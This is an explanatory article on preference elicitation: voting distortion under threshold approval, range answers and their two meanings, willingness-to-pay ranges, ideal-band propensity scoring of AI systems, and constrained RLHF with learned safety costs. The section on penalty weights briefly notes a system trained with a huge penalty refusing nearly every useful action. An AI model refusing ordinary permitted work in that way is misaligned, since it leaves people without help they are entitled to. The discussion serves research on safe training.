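A developer usually has to make one choice for many people, so it matters how much useful information their answers contain in total. Voting theory measures this with *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable welfare and the welfare of the option chosen using the limited answers collected. Welfare is the sum of everyone's utility, or how much each person values the outcome. A distortion of 1 means the chosen option always achieves the highest possible welfare, while a distortion of 3 means it may provide only a third of the welfare that another option would have.

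Suppose 100 people must choose between options A and B, and each person's utilities add up to 100 points. Fifty-one people give A 51 points and B 49. The other 49 people give B all 100. Rankings show only that A wins by 51 votes to 49, but B is worth 7,399 points in total, 2.8 times A's 2,601. If the organiser asks instead which options are worth at least 60 points, 49 people approve B and nobody approves A.

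The second question is a *threshold approval vote*, in which people mark every option whose utility reaches a stated level. Benade, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, compared it with three other ways to vote in participatory budgeting, where residents decide which public projects to fund from a limited budget. They concluded that threshold approval votes were "qualitatively superior", and experiments with data from real budgeting elections supported this. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, summarise the theoretical result that, with m projects, the guaranteed distortion is of order √m · log m for rankings and log² m for threshold approval votes. With natural logarithms and no constant factors, these are about 46 and 21 for 100 projects, and 921 and 85 for 10,000.

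The threshold result relies on choosing the threshold at random. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) proves that a threshold fixed in advance gives a weaker guarantee. Its method works for choosing either one winner or a committee, and allows several thresholds. With thresholds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, for example, each voter sorts the options into four bins. For each voter, the organiser gives each option the lowest utility its bin allows, then picks the option with the highest total across voters.

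The proof is short when there is one winner. Suppose n voters each have utilities that add up to 1. Let there be t thresholds, each smaller than the last by a factor of d, with the lowest at 1/(2m).

- An option above the lowest threshold gets at least 1/d of its true utility, and never more than its true utility.
- An option below the lowest threshold gets nothing. This loses less than 1/(2m) per voter, or n/(2m) in total.
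- The average option is worth n/m in total, so the best one is worth at least that much. The second kind of loss is therefore at most half of the best option's welfare.

At least half of the best option's welfare remains, and the method reduces that remainder by at most a factor of d, so the distortion is at most 2d. The thresholds fall from 1 to 1/(2m) in t steps, each dividing by d, so d is the t-th root of 2m. With one threshold, d is 2m and the distortion is at most 4m. With about log₂ m thresholds, d is at most 4 and the distortion is at most 8.

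A lottery can improve these guarantees. Latifian and colleagues choose an option completely at random half of the time and use the totals the other half, with slightly different thresholds. The table compares their guarantees for a single winner with the best possible results for rankings, which Ebadian and colleagues report:

| Answers collected | Distortion without a lottery | Distortion with a lottery |
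|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | Order of m² | Order of √m |
| One fixed threshold | At most 4m | At most 2√m |
| About log₂ m fixed thresholds | At most 8 | At most 4 |

For 100 options, asking about one threshold guarantees a distortion of at most 400 without a lottery and 20 with a lottery. Asking about seven thresholds reduces these limits to 8 and 4. Latifian and colleagues prove that no method using one fixed threshold can guarantee a distortion below order m, where m is the number of options, or below order √m with a lottery. A single threshold is therefore a large improvement on rankings without a lottery, but with a lottery its guarantee is of the same order as that of rankings.

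Academic conferences already use threshold votes when they ask reviewers to sort papers into those they are eager, willing or unwilling to review. Latifian and Voudouris (2024) give this example in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching*. They studied a simple version of the problem, in which each of n people receives one of n items, and found that a single threshold reduces the best distortion achievable without a lottery from order n² to order n.

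### The assumption of a shared scale

All of these guarantees for threshold votes assume that voters' utilities share a scale, with each person's adding up to 1. A threshold of 0.1 therefore means "worth at least a tenth of everything on the list". Few people could apply that standard accurately. One reviewer may mark a paper "willing" when another with the same interest would mark it "unwilling", and the proofs do not cover such differences. People can rank outcomes or compare them in pairs without a shared scale.

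The shared scale also gives everyone the same total influence, so a person who cares deeply about the result counts as much as one who is almost indifferent. It also makes the threshold depend on which options are listed. If the organiser adds ten attractive projects to a budget vote, each existing project becomes a smaller share of the total, and people who still value it just as much may have to stop approving it.

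The results also assume that people answer accurately. The budgeting result assumes that the utilities of separate projects can be added together, although a second playground in the same neighbourhood is probably worth less than the first. Since distortion describes the worst case, a method with higher distortion could still do better on ordinary votes.

Setting the threshold relative to each person's favourite option reduces the need for a shared scale. Anshelevich and colleagues studied this in a model where voters and options are points in space, and an option is worse for a voter the further away it is. If voters only rank the options, the best possible distortion is 3, even if the organiser knows the distances between the options. Asking each voter which options are at most about 2.4 times as far away as their favourite reduces it to 1 + √2, or about 2.4. If the organiser has only these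 approvals, without rankings or the distances between options, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of voters.

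## Asking for a range, and the two things a range can mean

A reader who answers a range question with "80 to 150 words" gives two thresholds at once. But people also use ranges to express uncertainty. Someone who says a meeting will start "between two and three" expects one starting time but doesn't know what it is.

A person who gives an acceptance range would accept every value in it. An *uncertainty interval* is a range that a person believes contains one unknown value, and many of the values in it may be unacceptable. *Capturing richer information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2021) illustrates the difference with dice. A complete list of the numbers on a die includes every number from 1 to 6. When two dice are rolled, the total can be anything from 2 to 12, but only one total will come up.

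### Two readers who give the same answer

Suppose two readers both ask for 80 to 150 words. The flexible reader wants a short summary and doesn't mind about the exact length. The unsure reader needs the summary for a newsletter whose editor has set a fixed length, and can't remember what it is. A few further questions separate them:

| Question | Flexible reader | Unsure reader |
|---|---|---|
| Would 80 words do? | Yes | Possibly |
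| Would both 80 and 150 words do? | Yes | No |
| Would it help to ask the editor? | No | Yes |

The last question is the most general test, because more information can shrink an uncertainty interval to a single value but won't do that to the range of someone who really doesn't mind which outcome they get.

Another reader might say "80 to 150 words" because the right summary length depends on the report, with 80 words for a news item and 150 for a scientific study. Every length in the range then suits some report, but 150 words would still be too long for the news item. Asking about a particular report removes this ambiguity.

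The two kinds of range also differ when people disagree. If one flexible reader accepts 80 to 100 words and another accepts 120 to 150, they want different things and no single summary will suit both. If two people give those same ranges as estimates of the newsletter's fixed length, at least one of them is wrong, and the editor can tell them the actual length.

The same problem arises without a numerical scale. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes asking people to select every answer they find reasonable, so one person can select both "yes" and "no". Making them choose one answer loses information when several are reasonable. But a person who is unsure might also select both, unless the instructions rule that out.

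### What happens if training confuses them

Suppose a developer treats the unsure reader's answer as an acceptance range and gives full reward for any length from 80 to 150 words. Suppose also that the newsletter's fixed length is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and that the editor will tolerate a difference of up to 10 words. A system that always writes 80 words has a 10/70 (14%) chance of satisfying the editor, because the fixed length must be between 80 and 90 words. Writing 115 words raises the chance to 20/70 (29%). Both lengths earn full reward, so training doesn't encourage the system to choose the better guess, or to ask the editor and get the length right every time.

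This error could be dangerous when the range is a drug dose. "Between 5 and 10 milligrams" might mean that any dose in that range is safe for the patient, or that the safe dose depends on a blood test that nobody has done yet.

The opposite error usually wastes effort. If a developer reads the flexible reader's range as uncertainty about one ideal length, the natural target is the middle, 115 words. The system might then pad a complete 85-word summary to bring it closer to a target the reader never had, or pester the reader about the exact length.

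Combining several people's answers can make this worse. Statisticians often weight each measurement by one over the square of the width of its range, so that uncertain measurements count less. Under that rule, a reader who accepts a 70-word span of lengths would count 1/49 as much as one who accepts a 10-word span. The developer would nearly ignore the most flexible readers because they are easy to please.

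### How well people draw ranges

Ellerby and colleagues tested whether people can give useful ranges of both kinds. They asked 40 people, mostly from one British university, to answer 63 questions by drawing an ellipse along a scale on a touchscreen, with the ends of the ellipse marking the ends of the range. They told people to draw a wider ellipse for greater uncertainty, vagueness or range, so the format did not separate the two meanings.

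In the first questions, participants only had to copy ranges from a chart of the lifespans of eight kinds of pet, such as 15 to 20 years for a cat. The widths they drew correlated with the widths on the chart at 0.89, and the midpoints at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. People could therefore use the format to report a range they already knew.

The researchers then showed participants sets of 35 marbles in five rows of seven, and asked how many marbles in each row were blue. At first they hid six marbles in every row, then three, then none. The hidden marbles created uncertainty. The rows could also contain different numbers of blue marbles, which created a true range. If one row had two blue marbles and another had five, the complete answer was "2 to 5", even with every marble visible.

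A statistical model estimated how much each source widened the ellipses. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the drawn range grew in step with the visible differences between rows, or with the share of marbles that were hidden:

| Source of width | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Visible differences between rows (true range) | 0.99 | 0.75 to 1.24 |
| Hidden marbles (uncertainty) | 0.78 | 0.62 to 0.95 |

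When people reported a true range, they gave close to its full width, but when they drew a range for something they couldn't see, they made it too narrow. Ellerby and colleagues connect this to extensive research on overconfidence, in which people give uncertainty intervals that miss the right value more often than they expect.

The marble result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it may seem, because the benchmark included every possible outcome. If each hidden marble has an even chance of being blue, all six in a particular row will be blue only 1 time in 64, and a person asked for a best estimate could sensibly leave that case out. Participants' reports of true ranges matched the benchmark well, but they were describing marbles they could see. The study did not test whether people are as accurate about ranges they have to judge for themselves, such as the summary lengths they would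 accept.

When hidden marbles and differences between rows occurred together, the ellipses were narrower than expected from the two separate effects. Participants may have struggled to combine the two, or assumed that the hidden marbles would even out the differences. A developer who receives only the range can't tell how much of its width came from each source.

Ellerby and colleagues also asked people how well certain words described them, including invented words such as "brendacious". Most responses to the invented words covered the whole scale, which clearly meant "I don't know" rather than "any answer is right". Some people instead marked only the centre, as they might on an ordinary rating scale, so their ignorance looked like a precise, neutral answer.

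A narrow range doesn't prove that the question was clear, either. The researchers asked people what a 10% recycling rate would become if it were to "increase by 50%". This could mean 15% (half as much again) or 60% (50 percentage points more). Only a minority drew a range from 15% to 60%. Most people settled on one reading, apparently without noticing the other.

### Why separate questions reduce overconfidence

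Drawing one ellipse is quick, and participants rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. But Ellerby and colleagues cite earlier studies, by Soll and Klayman and by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, in which people were less overconfident when they gave the parts of an interval in separate steps.

A likely explanation is that each question prompts a new search for evidence. When asked for the newsletter's length as a single range, the unsure reader may think of one plausible length, such as 115 words, and add a little on each side, so both ends depend on the same first guess. Asking "What is the shortest length the editor might want?" gives the reader a reason to recall the shortest items in past issues, and a separate question about the longest length brings other items to mind. The resulting interval draws on more evidence and is usually wider.

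Ellerby and colleagues suggest testing another remedy, which is to turn a question about uncertainty into one about a true range. A developer could ask which lengths the newsletter has printed before and use the answer to estimate the length the editor wants now. The reader would then report a spread of real cases, which people did well in the marble task.

When the reader is flexible, there is less error for separate questions to correct, because there is no single right length that the range could miss. Pushing a flexible reader to think of more and more extreme lengths could even produce a range wider than the reader would accept.

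### Being unsure about one's own preference

The unsure reader can find out the newsletter's length by asking the editor. A person can also be unsure about their own preference, and then there may be nobody to ask. *On preference imprecision* (Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 2015) measured this kind of uncertainty with lotteries.

One lottery offered a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17. Participants compared it with a list of guaranteed amounts, from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. For each amount, they could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. Someone who was sure of preferring the lottery up to £23, and the money from £27, had an *imprecision interval* from £23.50 to £26.50. Participants also had to choose a single point in their interval at which they would switch from the lottery to the money.

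The researchers analysed the answers of 79 people to 33 lotteries. On average, 87% of people reported some imprecision about each one. The intervals varied in a sensible way:

- As the gap between a lottery's two prizes grew from £4 to £24, the average interval grew from £1.00 to £6.55, staying at about a quarter of the gap.
- Intervals were narrower for lotteries with a nearly certain outcome, at about 15% of the gap between the best and worst prizes, compared with about 25% for the least certain lotteries.
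- When people valued 14 of the lotteries a second time, the average width changed by only about half a percent, and just one lottery showed a significant change.

The repeat came in the same 90-minute session, so it doesn't show whether the intervals would be the same a month later. People's switching points changed more on the second attempt for lotteries with wider intervals, and width accounted for 82% of the variation between lotteries. The link was much weaker for individual answers. Imprecision also didn't explain most of the well-known ways in which people's choices break the rules of expected utility theory, though some economists had hoped it would.

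An imprecision interval surrounds a single threshold, whereas an acceptance range has two, so each end of the range can have its own imprecision interval. The flexible reader might be sure that 60 words is too short and that 90 is enough, but unsure about 80. They might also be unsure about lengths around 150. A complete answer would then need four numbers to mark the range the reader would certainly accept and the doubtful zone on each side.

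At the end, Cubitt and colleagues picked one row of one table at random and paid the participant with the lottery or the money, whichever they had chosen in that row. This gave people a reason to choose their switching points carefully, but nothing rewarded them for reporting their unsure zone accurately, and Cubitt and colleagues write that there is no obvious way to reward this. Participants could have reported some imprecision just because the table had a column for it, although that would not easily explain the consistent patterns.

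### Paying people for honest ranges

Marketing researchers had already tried to reward people for an accurate range. In *Reservation Price as a Range*, Wang, Venkatesh and Chatterjee (2007) studied the reservation price, the most a buyer will pay. They noticed that earlier researchers had defined it in three ways: as the highest price at which a person will definitely buy, the price at which they are indifferent, and the lowest price at which they will definitely not buy. These are the same only if a person switches from "yes" to "no" at a single price.

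The ICERANGE method extends a procedure that the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. In the version for buyers, the buyer states the most they will pay, and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the buyer must buy at that price. Buyers do best by stating their true maximum, because understating it risks missing a good purchase and overstating it risks having to pay too much.

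ICERANGE replaces the random draw with a price that the seller has already fixed and sealed in an envelope. It asks the buyer for three prices:

1. The buyer states the highest price at which they would definitely buy. If the envelope price is at or below this, they must buy at the envelope price.
2. The buyer states the price at which they are indifferent. If the envelope price equals this, they draw a ball from an urn with one green ball and one red. They must buy if it is green and can't buy if it is red.
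3. The buyer states the price at which they would have only a 10% chance of buying. If the envelope price equals this, the urn contains one green ball and nine red.

For prices in between, the share of green balls changes linearly with the price. If a person would definitely buy at $3.00 and is indifferent at $3.50, an envelope price of $3.20 makes the share of green balls, and so the probability of purchase, 50 + 50 × (3.50 − 3.20) / (3.50 − 3.00), or 80%.

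Wang and colleagues tested the method on students who could buy a bar of Belgian chocolate or a bottle of Australian wine with their own money. In the chocolate study, 134 people used ICERANGE. On average they would definitely buy at $2.97, were indifferent at $3.48 and would definitely not buy at $4.19. The range was wider than 50 cents for 106 of them.

Before opening the envelope, the researchers offered each person the product at a special price and compared the decision with the prediction from that person's answers. The table gives the average prediction error, where 0 is perfect:

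| Method | Chocolate | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| ICERANGE | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| One price, also with a sealed envelope | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Questions with no obligation to buy | 0.32 to 0.34 | Not tested |

ICERANGE made the best predictions for both products. Its lead over the single-price version was clear for wine, though that study had just 91 participants across three methods, and only marginally significant for chocolate (p < 0.10). People in the chocolate study rated ICERANGE 3.9 out of 5 for ease of understanding, against 4.4 for the single-price version.

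It is less clear whether the urn rewards an honest range. Wang and colleagues argue that a false answer would give buyers a higher or lower chance of buying than they want. This assumes that some buyers want to leave the purchase partly to chance. Someone who values the chocolate at exactly $3.40 should give that price three times, because any spread would leave good purchases to chance. Under expected utility theory, even a buyer who is unsure how good the chocolate is should have a single price above which it isn't worth buying.

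So a wide range might partly reflect a willingness to gamble. Cubitt and colleagues considered flipping a coin whenever the selected row fell in a person's unsure zone, but rejected the idea because it would mix imprecision with a liking or dislike for an extra gamble. The ranges did help to predict what people bought, and this is therefore better evidence for ICERANGE than its urn-based incentives are.

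The chocolate study also found wider ranges among people who were less sure of their own preferences (a correlation of 0.28) and among those who were less sure about the product (0.24). More information about the chocolate might narrow the second group's ranges, but it wouldn't necessarily help people who don't know what they like. The wine study found weaker correlations that were not statistically significant.

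### What a single number leaves out

If people have a range in mind, a question that asks for one number makes them choose a point in it. Dost and Wilken (2012), in *Measuring willingness to pay as a range, revisited*, found that traditional single-price questions recover the midpoint of the range. They also developed a method that is simpler than ICERANGE and performs comparably.

The other studies' results differ somewhat on whether a single answer falls at the midpoint of a range. In the chocolate study, people who gave a single price named $2.94 on average, almost exactly the price at which the ICERANGE group would definitely buy. Cubitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between switching points and midpoints across 33 lotteries, but the two differed significantly for 11 of them, and in ten of those the switching point was lower. A single answer may therefore come from the middle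 of a range or from its cautious end, depending on the method and what is at stake.

A seller can know the exact midpoint of every customer's range and still choose a poor price. Suppose each of 100 customers will certainly buy at $2 and certainly not at $4, with the chance of buying falling evenly between those prices. If they all name $3, the seller expects 100 sales and $300. But only about half of them would buy at $3, bringing in about $150, while a price of $2 would sell to everyone and bring in $200. In simulations, Dost and Wilken found that single-price methods identified the most profitable price only in rather artificial conditions.

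One reader might accept 80 to 150 words for the summary, and another only 110 to 120. Both ranges have a midpoint of 115, so a developer who was told only "about 115" couldn't tell which reader had answered.

### Scoring AI behaviour by an ideal band

Recent work on evaluating AI systems uses ranges to describe behaviour that can fail in two directions, such as an adviser taking too many risks or too few. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call tendencies like risk-taking propensities. Each test question has an *ideal band*, which works like an acceptance range because a system is likely to answer correctly if its propensity falls anywhere inside it.

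The basic formula multiplies two S-shaped curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, and a sets how sharply success falls at the ends. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the curve that the Bradley–Terry model also uses. The curve for the lower end is close to 0 when the system has too little of the propensity, and the curve for the upper end is close to 0 when it has too much. The formula multiplies the two curves, so success is unlikely in either case.

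A is a scaling factor. Without it, the highest chance of success would depend on the width of the band. With a = 1 and a band one level wide, even a system exactly in the middle would succeed only 39% of the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct this in two steps. They first replace a with a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band. This makes the curves steeper for narrow bands. They then set A = 1 / σ(a′r)². The chance of success is then 1 in the middle of the band and, for a broad range of settings, about one half at each end.

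One of their test questions offers three cars and is meant to detect a preference for red or blue. The yellow car has the best fuel efficiency, so it is the right answer. The band runs from −2 to +2, where negative numbers mean a preference for blue and positive numbers a preference for red. With a = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Strength of preference, for either colour | Chance of choosing the yellow car |
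|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 17% |

If the upper end of the band moves to infinity, the upper curve becomes 1 everywhere. The formula then reduces to a standard model of ability, in which a more capable system always has a better chance.

Like a summary's length, the band needs two numbers, because bands with opposite requirements can have the same midpoint. A colour preference has no effect on an arithmetic question, so the band has no limits. Another question might require exactly no preference, so its band would be the single point 0. Both bands have a midpoint of 0. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues compared bands with their midpoints by predicting which of 360 questions language models would get right. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, replacing each band with its midpoint reduced accuracy by 0.009 to 0.017. The loss was small but statistically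 significant in five of six comparisons.

Language models, not people, estimated these bands. The researchers wrote a scale from −3 to +3 for each propensity and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to judge every question. They had it estimate the two ends of each band separately, first working down from 0 until a system at that level would probably answer wrongly, then returning to 0 and working up. This resembles the separate steps that reduce people's overconfidence, but the researchers did not test whether it has the same effect on a language model.

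*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities and 8,376 questions. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then estimated the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. GPT-5.1 tended to widen short bands and narrow long ones. It matched only 8.8% of the bands from −3 to 0, compared with 59.7% of those from −2 to +3.

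These figures measure agreement between two language models, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the bands have no ground truth. People affected by a system's behaviour might set different limits. GPT-5.1 also had to return one band per question and could not report uncertainty separately, so an extra level at one end could mean either that the level was acceptable or that the band's limit was uncertain.

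## Learning constraints from people's safe and unsafe labels

The reader who wants short summaries also has the constraint that a summary must include any safety warning in the report. Penalizing summaries that omit the warning may not teach this rule. If a developer subtracts 5 points from the reward of every such summary, one that omits the warning still gets a higher reward than one that includes it when it is more than 5 points better in other ways.

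A large enough penalty works like a constraint. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, calculate how large it has to be for a task with L steps and a reward between −M and M at each step. The total reward lies between −LM and LM, so an unsafe attempt can outscore a safe one by at most 2LM. A penalty above 2LM therefore makes every safe attempt score higher than every unsafe one. For 100 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty must be over 200.

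Developers often don't know the largest possible reward, and a very large penalty may make the system refuse nearly every useful action. If a violation loses 200 points and an action earns 1, the system should refuse the action whenever the chance of a violation is above 0.5%. It is often easier to decide how much harm is tolerable than how many points to deduct for a violation.

### The constrained problem

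Researchers therefore separate the reward R, which measures how useful an output is, from a cost C, which measures how harmful it is. The standard problem, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states it, is:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E means the average over the outputs the system produces, and d is the limit. Most methods turn this into a single quantity that training can raise:

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

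The number λ (lambda), called the *Lagrange multiplier*, is never negative. Training alternates between adjusting the system to raise the whole quantity and adjusting λ, increasing it if the average cost is above d and reducing it if the cost is below.

Suppose the cost is a summary's length, the limit is 150 words, and the reward is 60 times the natural logarithm of the length. When the summary has x words, an extra word is worth 60/x points. The system keeps adding words until the next one is worth no more than λ, the penalty per word. At λ = 0.3 it writes 200 words, which is over the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 0.5 it writes 120 words, which is under the limit, so λ falls. λ settles at 0.4, where the summary has 150 words.

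The multiplier λ is still a penalty weight, but the developer doesn't have to guess it because training finds the value that meets the limit. The average cost is noisy, so *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for systems that handle both images and text, updates λ from a moving average of recent costs.

### What people supply

The formula requires a numerical measure of harm for every output, which few people could give. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked crowdworkers for simpler judgements. They first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

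The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model in the same way. But like rewards, costs learned only from comparisons have no zero point, so they can't show whether an answer is within the limit.

The safe and unsafe labels supply the missing zero point. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of 0. They treat the label "unsafe" as a judgement that the real answer is more harmful than this imaginary one. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives:

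P(labelled unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

An answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being labelled "unsafe", and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance. The borderline answer's cost is fixed at 0, so nobody has to write that answer. The threshold technique also uses a fixed reference, but here the reference is imaginary and each labeller has to supply the standard.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers. On their own test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also judged the final model more helpful than the original. Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively) than when they gave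 one overall preference (61.65%).

The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, training did too little to reduce harm, and with weights of 5 or more it did too little to improve helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer to the adjustable multiplier's results but still did worse, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should lead to the same best behaviour, so either adjusting the weight during training helped in itself, or the right weight lay between the ones they tried.

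### A limit on the average permits single violations

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that this lets very safe answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe.

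A trained model can meet a cost limit on average while some of its answers exceed it. Peng and colleagues tested a model that Dai and colleagues had released and found an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, but 9.4% of its answers had a positive cost.

They fix this by counting only the harmful part of each cost, replacing negative values of C with 0. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, so safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. The multiplier rises as long as any violations remain and never falls. With the same starting model, Alpaca-7B, this change raised the share of answers with no positive cost to 96.08%, and the reward model also scored the answers as more helpful.

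The 96.08% is probably too high, because the cost model that measured it was also used in training. GPT-4, judging a mostly different set of prompts, rated 72.03% of the answers safe, compared with 51.16% for the earlier model. Peng and colleagues also cap the multiplier to keep training manageable, so their method penalizes each violation heavily, but a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty.

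*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that keep the constraint but change what it limits. One requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Labelling longer stretches of behaviour

A robot's run may last a thousand steps, so labelling each step would take too long. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, divide each run into segments and ask for one label per segment. People label a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The researchers chose this rule because they expected people to be less consistent if they had to weigh how many unsafe moments a segment contained.

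Their method then gives every moment its segment's label, so if a car drives normally for nine seconds and swerves in the tenth, all nine seconds of normal driving are labelled unsafe. But normal driving also appears in many safe segments, and the method treats a moment as unsafe only if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. With enough labels, the only remaining errors are safe moments treated as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a system that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. But their method assumes that the developer already knows the limit, such as how many unsafe moments to allow in a run.

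### Why correct labels can still give the wrong limit

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn both the cost and the limit from comparisons and safe/unsafe labels. They found that a cost model fitted with the usual Bradley–Terry method tends to underestimate danger, even when it distinguishes safe runs from unsafe ones well.

Accidents often lead to more accidents. A robot that hits one obstacle may be stuck among several, so most runs have few collisions and a small number have very many. Suppose the limit is an average of 20 collisions per run. Nine runs have 12 collisions each and the tenth has 120, so the average is 22.8 and the robot is over the limit. A cost model could give each of the nine safe runs a cost of −1 and the unsafe run a cost of 4. All ten labels are correct, but the average cost is −0.5, so the robot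 appears to be within the limit.

Training does little to correct this. At a cost of 4, the formula already gives the bad run a 98% chance of being labelled unsafe, so hardly any error is left to reduce. The label records that the run exceeded the limit, but not by how much.

Li and colleagues add a *dead zone*, a margin of width δ above zero that the costs of unsafe runs must clear. For these runs, the formula uses C − δ in place of C. With δ = 1, a cost of 4 gives only a 95% chance of the right label, and the push towards a higher cost is about 2.6 times stronger than without the margin. Li and colleagues prove that this gives every unsafe run a higher cost than ordinary training would. The proof assumes that each run's cost can change independently, but a real cost model computes them all from shared parameters. The proof also doesn't show that costs rise by the right amount, so the method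 adjusts δ during training, using a few new labels to check whether the model predicts the right share of unsafe runs.

The main tests used simulated robots. A program that knew the true costs answered 20,000 queries without errors, 18,000 of them before the robot's training began. In the three navigation tasks, each collision had a cost of 1:

| Task | Limit | True costs known | Ordinary Bradley–Terry cost | With dead zone | Segment labels |
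|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 8.20 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 20.05 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 4.26 |

With the ordinary cost model, the robot exceeded the limit in all three tasks. In the first, the learned cost averaged 0.12, close to its limit of zero, while the true cost was 26.97. A developer who saw only the learned cost would have thought the robot was safe enough. Testing the cost model's accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In the button task, the ordinary model classified 82% of runs correctly and the dead-zone model 80%, yet the ordinary model led to far more collisions.

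The method of Chirra and colleagues, shown in the last column, was as cautious as their theory predicts. It also earned much less reward, with 5.78 in the first task against 23.41 for the dead-zone method. Chirra and colleagues had themselves reported nearly optimal results, but their method does worse when each label covers a longer stretch of behaviour.

Only the language test used labels from people, taken from the Safe RLHF dataset. On a small Llama model, the dead-zone method had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues call this test preliminary and acknowledge that their method assumes consistent, noise-free labels.

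### Learning behaviour directly from the labels

If a poor cost model can mislead training, a developer might prefer to do without one. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train a system directly on recorded clips, using comparisons of how well the task is done in different clips and a safe or unsafe label for each clip. The method, PreSa, has no separate reward or cost model, much as DPO has no separate reward model.

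PreSa gives each clip a score, which is higher the more likely the trained system is to act as in the clip, relative to the system it started from. It compares this score with the average for all clips:

P(clip is safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − average score)))

A system predicts the labels well if it has become more likely to imitate safe clips and less likely to imitate unsafe ones. PreSa trains the system to fit the comparisons and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average probability of the correct label at or above a set level, such as 95%. In a simulated drone task, raising that level from 55% to 95% reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, below the limit of 1, and reduced the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54.

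This constraint is less direct than a limit on collisions because it applies to how well the system tells safe recorded clips from unsafe ones. A system can satisfy it and still have accidents in situations that the clips don't cover. The constraint is also an average, so some unsafe clips may remain likely.

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, again with labels generated from the true costs. It stayed within the limit on 31 of them, compared with 12 for a version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks, but usually earned less reward:

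| Group of tasks | PreSa: cost | PreSa: reward | Adapted Safe RLHF: cost | Adapted Safe RLHF: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (21 tasks) | 1.23 | 0.25 | 1.70 | 0.32 |
| BulletGym (8 tasks) | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.51 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.37 |

PreSa's average cost in the largest group was still above the limit of 1, mainly because of a few tasks with very high costs.

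People supplied the labels for two driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn, and rated the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated 85% of PreSa's drives safe, against 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF and 77% for a third system trained only on overall preferences that mixed safety with performance. PreSa's higher rating than the third system is the best evidence here that asking about safety separately adds something to asking for preferences, but it comes from only ten drives per method across three training runs.

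### Why training settles on the limit

All these methods share a weakness that better labels only partly remove. If a behaviour's cost is below the limit d, and slightly more cost would bring slightly more reward, training can improve the behaviour without breaking the constraint. So when reward keeps rising with cost all the way up to the limit, the best allowed behaviour has a cost of exactly d.

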